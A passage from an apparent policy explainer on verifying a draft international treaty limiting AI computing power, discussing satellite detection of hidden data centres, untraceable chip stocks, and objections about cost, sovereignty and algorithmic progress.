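The main test of the limit is Joshua Clymer's image classifier, a program that decides whether a satellite picture shows a data centre. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. They don't report the sample size, so it is unclear how many large sites the classifier recognised.

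A perfect score on 30 large sites would still be compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Missing all four small sites is likewise compatible with a classifier that finds up to half of such sites. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier might begin to fail anywhere in that range.

A search of a whole country would also produce false alarms. If a classifier checked a million ordinary buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have 1,000 addresses to rule out, and the draft treaty allows 20 challenge inspections a year. Even a correct result would show only that a building is a data centre, not that it contains AI chips.

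Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their limit is based on this one piece of open research. A greater effort might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public ones. But if a state tried to hide its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out undetected ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they think one of 100,000 would be difficult to hide.

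### How much could be hidden?

The same paper uses ownership data to estimate the maximum size of a hidden cluster. Epoch AI's count for the end of 2025 includes 4.5 million H100e without a named owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this, leaving roughly a million H100e, or 5% of the world total. They reason that no hidden cluster could be much larger than that.

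This probably overstates what is hidden, because the unnamed owners are not all secret. They include CoreWeave, whose chips at Denton and Marble are on Epoch AI's own list of sites.

The chips could also be spread across many sites. A single cluster of a million H100e would need about 890 MW of IT power even with GB300s, nearly as much as Colossus 2 had in the autumn of 2026, and would be very hard to miss. If the same chips were divided among 100 sites of 10,000 H100e each, every site would be at the edge of what satellites can find, and with 1,000 sites each would be well below that threshold. A limit of a million H100e is therefore more useful when applied to the total than to any one cluster.

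But this figure is not a firm limit on the total. A chip with a known owner can still be in an undeclared building, and a government could run a secret project on chips belonging to a well-known company. The figure is also a year old, and the world's stock has grown by more than half since then. If the untraceable share is still 5%, it now amounts to about 1.6 million H100e.

Only an inventory of chips by location can show whether there are undeclared sites. Scher and colleagues therefore insist on finding old chips, even though new ones will soon outnumber them.

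### Objections to the draft treaty

One objection is that any chip limit would eventually fail as training came to need less compute, and the treaty would then have to cover computers in people's homes. Scher and colleagues accept an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability to a third each year. After three years, a model that now takes 10^24 operations would need about 3.7 × 10^22, and 16 H100s could train it in 27 days.

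They propose restricting the research as well. That would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and they say such bans are normally a bad idea. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them. But they admit that a small group working with ordinary computers on a different kind of AI might escape notice. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect that, as the threshold falls, the search for hidden sites will fail before chip monitoring does, because each monitored chip stays under control however small the dangerous quantity becomes.

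Governments may also refuse to let foreign inspectors into military or commercial data centres. The draft would allow less physical access and more automated checks at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues cite the hundreds of inspections that the United States and the Soviet Union's successors accepted in the first few years of the START I treaty, and the more than 700 nuclear facilities that international inspectors monitor. These precedents show that rivals can accept inspections, but there are far fewer nuclear sites than buildings that could hold 17 H100s. The technical studies also mostly leave out the politics. Koopmanschap and Barten didn't assess legal, commercial or sovereignty problems, or how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

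Governments could also abuse a monitoring system at home. Listing every cluster, placing inspectors inside and perhaps being able to switch the chips off would give them a lot of power. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement action and would exempt small users from the system. Scher and colleagues argue that a private company with a superintelligent AI would concentrate power much more than monitoring would, but this will persuade only people who think such an AI is likely soon.

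The economic cost would be large, and the draft contains no overall estimate. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 operations. Companies could keep running them but could not train successors of that size without an exemption. Owners of small clusters would have to pay for the move or persuade their governments to. Scher and colleagues accept these losses because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. Someone who puts the chance much lower could accept their account of verification and still reject the treaty.

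A higher threshold would lower the cost and leave fewer sites to search. The 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect. A treaty on AI computing power could similarly start with sites above 10,000 H100e and add smaller ones as inspection improved, though some owners might use the delay to hide chips.

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for their treaty did not yet exist and sketched a more gradual route, in which the United States and China would begin with limited declarations about their chips. Later, the two countries would exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems, including the hardware those systems use and the location and capacity of the data centres. Compulsory consolidation would come only after both countries had tested ways to check each other's reports.
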